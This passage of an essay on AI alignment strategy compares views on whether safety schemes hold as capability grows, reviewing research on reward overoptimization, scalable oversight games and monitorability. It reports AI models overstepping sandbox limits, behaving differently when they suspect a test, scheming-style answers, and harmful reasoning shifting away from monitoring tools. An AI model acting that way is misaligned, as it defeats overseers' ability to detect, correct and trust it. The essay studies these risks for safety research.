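The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) sets an upper limit on the AI capability that a solution must handle. By his definition, people have solved the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, and thereby gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, without a "loss of control". He uses that phrase to mean that AIs seeking power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on Earth. A superintelligent AI is vastly better than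 human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but it need not be close to the most capable AI possible.

He explicitly does not require "safety at all scales", the ability to continue safely to the most powerful AI possible. He argues that people should not try to think through all the problems of such systems now, or assume that one set of techniques must work throughout. Instead, they should get the first safe superintelligences to help with the next step, and he expects these AIs to do practically all the work. If the AIs reported that they could not find a safe way to go further, that would be a serious problem, but people working alone would not have done any better.

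This is much less than Garrabrant asks for, but the range is still wide, since a scheme has to hold all the way up to superintelligence. Carlsmith sees a case for aiming first at AIs nearer to human level, perhaps with uneven abilities, because they might already be able to improve the safety situation radically. He also allows for what he calls "handling" the problem, in which people build superintelligent agents but can use them safely only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive conditions.

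The plan depends on each generation of AI wanting to keep the next one safe and helpful. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving that, ten in a row will succeed only about 60% of the time. People can improve these odds by stopping when the AIs advise it, but the AIs must be honest about their doubts, and every developer must follow that advice. Carlsmith acknowledges that some developers may not. His definition allows for one developer succeeding while a dangerous AI is already loose elsewhere, or while less careful rivals hold most of the power. He left these cases out to focus on the technical problem, and says that solving it would not be enough.

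### Keeping imperfect ideas

Another reader of *Robustness to Scale* worried about its effect on research. Someone with a bright but flawed idea might read the post, see that the idea does not scale, and drop it, when more experienced people could have saved part of it. The reader preferred that people publish such proposals along with their known failures, so that others can criticize them and perhaps find new approaches. The reader did not accuse Garrabrant of demanding that people offer something totally scalable or keep quiet. But another commenter remarked that people should not be discouraged from pressing an objection just because the author acknowledged it at the start.

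Such ideas fit Garrabrant's fallback of using fragile systems with care. Publishing a scheme along with its failures provides the information needed to use it carefully. But that information only helps if the people running the system can estimate its capability and are willing to stop, and a developer who is behind in a race has a reason to go a little further.

### Usefulness and security

In 2019, Shah gave a more general reason to expect ordinary progress to help. People make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. Parts combined at random either do not work or have unintended side effects. Better understanding of AI, for example through tools that show what a network is doing, is therefore worth having even if it brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time to work on alignment.

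Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied that understanding can make a system more useful without making it more secure. When developers make an AI more powerful, they also strengthen anything in it that works against them. He compared this to prison staff who have inmates do chores. If the staff start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there, and they will get more work done. But inmates who planned to tunnel out from block 17 will tunnel from block 18 instead. Similarly, a tool that reveals some kinds of harmful reasoning may only shift that reasoning to where the tool does not reach. Shah himself added that if developers use the tool during training, they select for models whose harmful reasoning it cannot detect.

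But Shah thought people could avoid the conflict Pace was preparing for. He argued that they should make AI that tries to do what they want, so that it never becomes an adversary. If they can't, they can keep it from becoming too powerful or not build it. Securing a hostile AI far more capable than they are should be the last resort. A detector for early signs of hostility would need a very low failure rate, but it would not have to withstand a brilliant attacker, because it would operate before one existed. Shah said that all this assumed continuous progress and that he would be much less optimistic without it. That August he had put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90%, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual development would let researchers correct problems as they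 appeared.

A participant who defended MIRI's position answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid ever facing a hostile superintelligence, but doubts that this will be easy. He therefore wants a method that still works if people accidentally create far more optimization than they intended. Shah agreed that such a method would be better, other things being equal, but expected it to take much more time and effort. He said that whether people have that much to spare is an empirical question.

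## Where the two views part, and what measurements show

Much of the dispute is about how much people can learn about the next AI system by testing the current one. A scheme that works within a known range of capability is enough only if capability changes in predictable steps, good behavior carries over from one step to the next, and overseers keep up with the systems they oversee. Researchers have measured parts of this, though mostly on systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

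### How far capability moves between checks

If Garrabrant is right that AI is still low on a logistic curve, systems will soon move beyond the range of capabilities that people have tested. DeepMind's plan assumes that this will happen without large jumps in capability from small increases in inputs.

Two sets of scores give an idea of the recent pace of AI progress. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of the tasks its researchers gave them in March 2026 and 46% in October.

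Percentages are awkward to compare because they cannot exceed 100, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) have no such ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, the odds rose about 33-fold in 22 months, doubling every 4.4 months. On OpenAI's tasks, they rose almost threefold in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. The close match is probably luck, since the tasks are so different. But if the odds on some ability do double every four and a half months, a system that succeeds 23% of the time will succeed about 32% of the time three months later and 65% after a year. At this pace, a developer who tests quarterly has much less to fear than one who tests annually.

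This calculation assumes steady growth, but two scores fit a smooth climb and one big jump in the middle equally well. The scores also leave out how much more computing power and research effort went into the later systems, which DeepMind's assumption is about.

A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability in other ways too. Much dangerous or useful work lacks the definite answers that exam questions have. Tools can raise a score without any change in the model. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give their agents, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, which would make the figures understate the gain. An average can also hide very uneven skill. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing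 code to run models. A safety scheme may depend on one particular ability, which can change much more than the average does.

Some apparent jumps come from the way people score a test. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 small language models with different amounts of computing power and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge that some researchers had thought improved unpredictably. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. Computing power explained 28% of the variation in loss with the usual multiple-choice format and 61% with a modified format, though the models' best accuracy hardly changed. With the modified format, loss predicted accuracy along an S-shaped curve, even for models from other developers.

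This is good evidence for continuity, but on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, a small and predictable fall in loss brings a large rise in accuracy. Developers who track only whether a system succeeds at a dangerous task may see no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise. Tracking the probability of each correct step gives them more warning.

A developer could test the continuity assumption by publishing, before each training run, the range of scores it expects on specific dangerous abilities. If many systems in a row scored within their predicted ranges, the developer would have reason to trust its safety margins. A score far above the range would show that the margins were too small. MIRI could still object that the ability that matters may be one that nobody thought to test.

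### Whether good behavior carries over

DeepMind expects tests on successive systems to reveal problems in time to fix them, and MIRI does not. Goodhart's law is a convenient case for comparing these expectations, because researchers can optimize a proxy a little harder each time and see when further optimization stops helping.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers use it as a proxy for human judgment. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the researchers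 picked the one with the highest proxy score.

Picking the best of more answers is a way of optimizing harder. They measured this by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the starting model. For the best of *n* answers it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the true reward follows

true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

The constant *a* is the initial gain from optimizing, and *b* is how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The drop is probably extremal Goodhart, since the chosen answers become less like those the proxy was trained on.

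Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. The true reward rises to a peak of 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, but the experiments stopped at 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2. A tester who stopped there would see only improvement. With a worse proxy, where *b* is 0.25, the reward peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers, so the same tester would see it fall.

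But even the tester with the better proxy gets some warning. At *d* = 3.2 the true reward is about 2.2, whereas a straight line would have reached 3.2, and the tester can use this bend to estimate where the peak will be. Gao and colleagues showed that such estimates can work. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

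This supports the idea that people can work out a scheme's range before they reach its end. The result also depends on having the true reward for comparison, which designers outside such an experiment do not have. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. Contrary to their expectations, they found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

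They also calculated the effect of replacing the proxy during optimization by collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model. Their formula for reinforcement learning multiplies *b* by ln *d* instead of by *d*. Under it, splitting the same total optimization into *k* rounds adds *bd* ln *k* to the true reward. They assume that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, so that each new proxy is as good a guide to the new model's answers as the last one was to the old model's. People who doubt that repairs can keep up with capability would dispute that assumption.

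Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem of overoptimization.

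Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how hard developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

They proved this for a simplified model and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons. The data fit well, though a plain logarithm of *M* fit nearly as well in some settings. According to the formula, *K* should grow in step with ln *M*. Developers who allow less forgo some of the benefit, and those who allow more risk over-optimizing. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln *M* only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

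This kind of result is useful for the known-range view because it ties the safe amount of optimization to something developers can count. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the true reward, and they used a large reward model in place of people. They also kept the language model fixed, so their formula for how hard to optimize it does not show how a more capable model would behave.

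Held and colleagues came closer to that question because they varied scale and kept the training recipe the same. They measured how much probability their models gave to risky answers on a large set of questions about AI behavior. Answers that favored self-improvement, gaining influence or self-replication became more likely as computing power grew. The probability of scheming answers stayed roughly flat. The probability of answers that favored incorrigibility, or resistance to correction, was flat with one set of training data and fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power with the other two.

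All of these averages stayed within a few points of 50%, and the models had not gone through the later training that turns them into assistants. Such a model's questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what a capable agent would do. The result is more useful as a warning against relying on one overall safety score, since that score could stay level while some risks rose and others fell. The same study found a similar divergence in an ordinary skill. With one set of training data, the smallest models did about equally well on Nigerian and Singaporean English, but at the largest budget, performance trailed American English by about 5% on Nigerian English and 2% on Singaporean English.

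*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether larger models are harder to attack with text designed to make them err. Without safety training, size did not reliably help. In classifying movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size.

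The researchers then trained models on examples of attacks. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though each example took more computation to process. At every size, attackers gained if both sides doubled their computing power, but their advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, defenders would eventually have the advantage. A tester who had seen results from only one task would have misjudged the effect of scale, too optimistically from the movie reviews or too pessimistically from the spam results.

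Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Behavior can therefore improve from one model to a later one, but these figures do not isolate the effect of scale, because Anthropic also changed how it trained the models.

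Such improvements may instead reflect models noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disagree about whether training or awareness of the test made newer models behave better in one AISI evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of an alignment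 test in 96% of cases, and such suspicions make measurements of behavior harder to trust.

A more decisive experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would train assistants of increasing size by one method, predict how often the next one would misbehave, and then test it in conditions it could not distinguish from real use. A series of correct predictions would favor DeepMind's view, at least for the sizes tested. MIRI's view would gain support if misbehavior stayed rare and then rose far above the prediction. Making the tests indistinguishable from real use is the hardest part, and it gets harder as models become better at recognizing tests.

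### Whether overseers can keep up

Some of Garrabrant's readers thought people could keep the capability gap between two components small by measuring it. The experiments on this use separate models, whereas his suggester and checker are parts of one system.

A common yardstick is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *E<sub>G</sub>* and its opponent's is *E<sub>H</sub>*, the overseer's chance of winning is

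1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*E<sub>H</sub>* − *E<sub>G</sub>*)/400</sup>)

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a general rating and a separate rating for each side of an oversight game. The general ratings come from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answers better. In the paper's account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general capability, and levels off when the model plays about as well as possible. The slope can differ between the two sides. If both sides start level and gain half a point of game skill per general point, an overseer with a general rating 400 points below its opponent's is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24%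 of the time.

They fitted such lines to four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
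| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, opponents faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseers improve, opponents do not |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, but it is less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The slopes for debate are still encouraging, since more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better because they more often produced a working flaw, not because they hid it better.

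The estimates already include oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose equally capable models win the oversight game equally often, and skill at the game rises one for one with general capability. Oversight across a 400-point gap then has a 9% chance of succeeding in one stage, but only about 6% in two stages of 200 points each.

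Splitting oversight into stages helps when the game favors the overseer. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the total capability gap is 800 points. In a single stage, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four stages, each opponent is only 200 points more capable than the overseer, so the overseer is 200 points ahead in the game. It wins each stage with probability 76% and all four with probability 33%. Using more than four stages lowers the probability of winning them all.

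A one-in-three chance is far from safe. To succeed 99% of the time in a single stage, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points in the game. It therefore needs more than a small gap in general capability. Its job has to be much easier than its opponent's, as it would be if checking a plan took far less skill than finding a bad plan that passes. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and in which its skill rises faster with capability.

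The figures come from extrapolating straight lines, which assumes that neither side's skill levels off. The opponents were ordinary models told to act deceptively, and they may be worse at deception than models trained for it. In the debate game, both debaters argued their assigned sides in earnest, but capable debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

Newer work tests such methods in settings closer to how developers would use them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares ways for a weaker judge to score a stronger model's answers for use in training. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, and in debate it also sees a critic's arguments, which the study finds helpful. *The Oversight Game* (2025), reviewing earlier work, reaches a more limited conclusion: weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the capability gap is too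 large. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest that each method works over a limited range of capability gaps, which someone needs to measure.

The range can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, so the monitor depends on that reasoning being informative. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how well today's oversight would withstand advances in capability. The institute has since tracked the properties that make a model easy to monitor, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of them are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a new model's reasoning is less informative, a monitor can become less effective even when the capability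 gap between the two is the same as before.

Developers could find out whether an overseer is good enough by repeatedly testing it at its actual job, against models trained to get past it, as both improve. A success rate that stayed near 99% through several generations would be good evidence that the gap is manageable for that job. A steady decline, even from a high starting point, would let developers estimate when to stop relying on that overseer.
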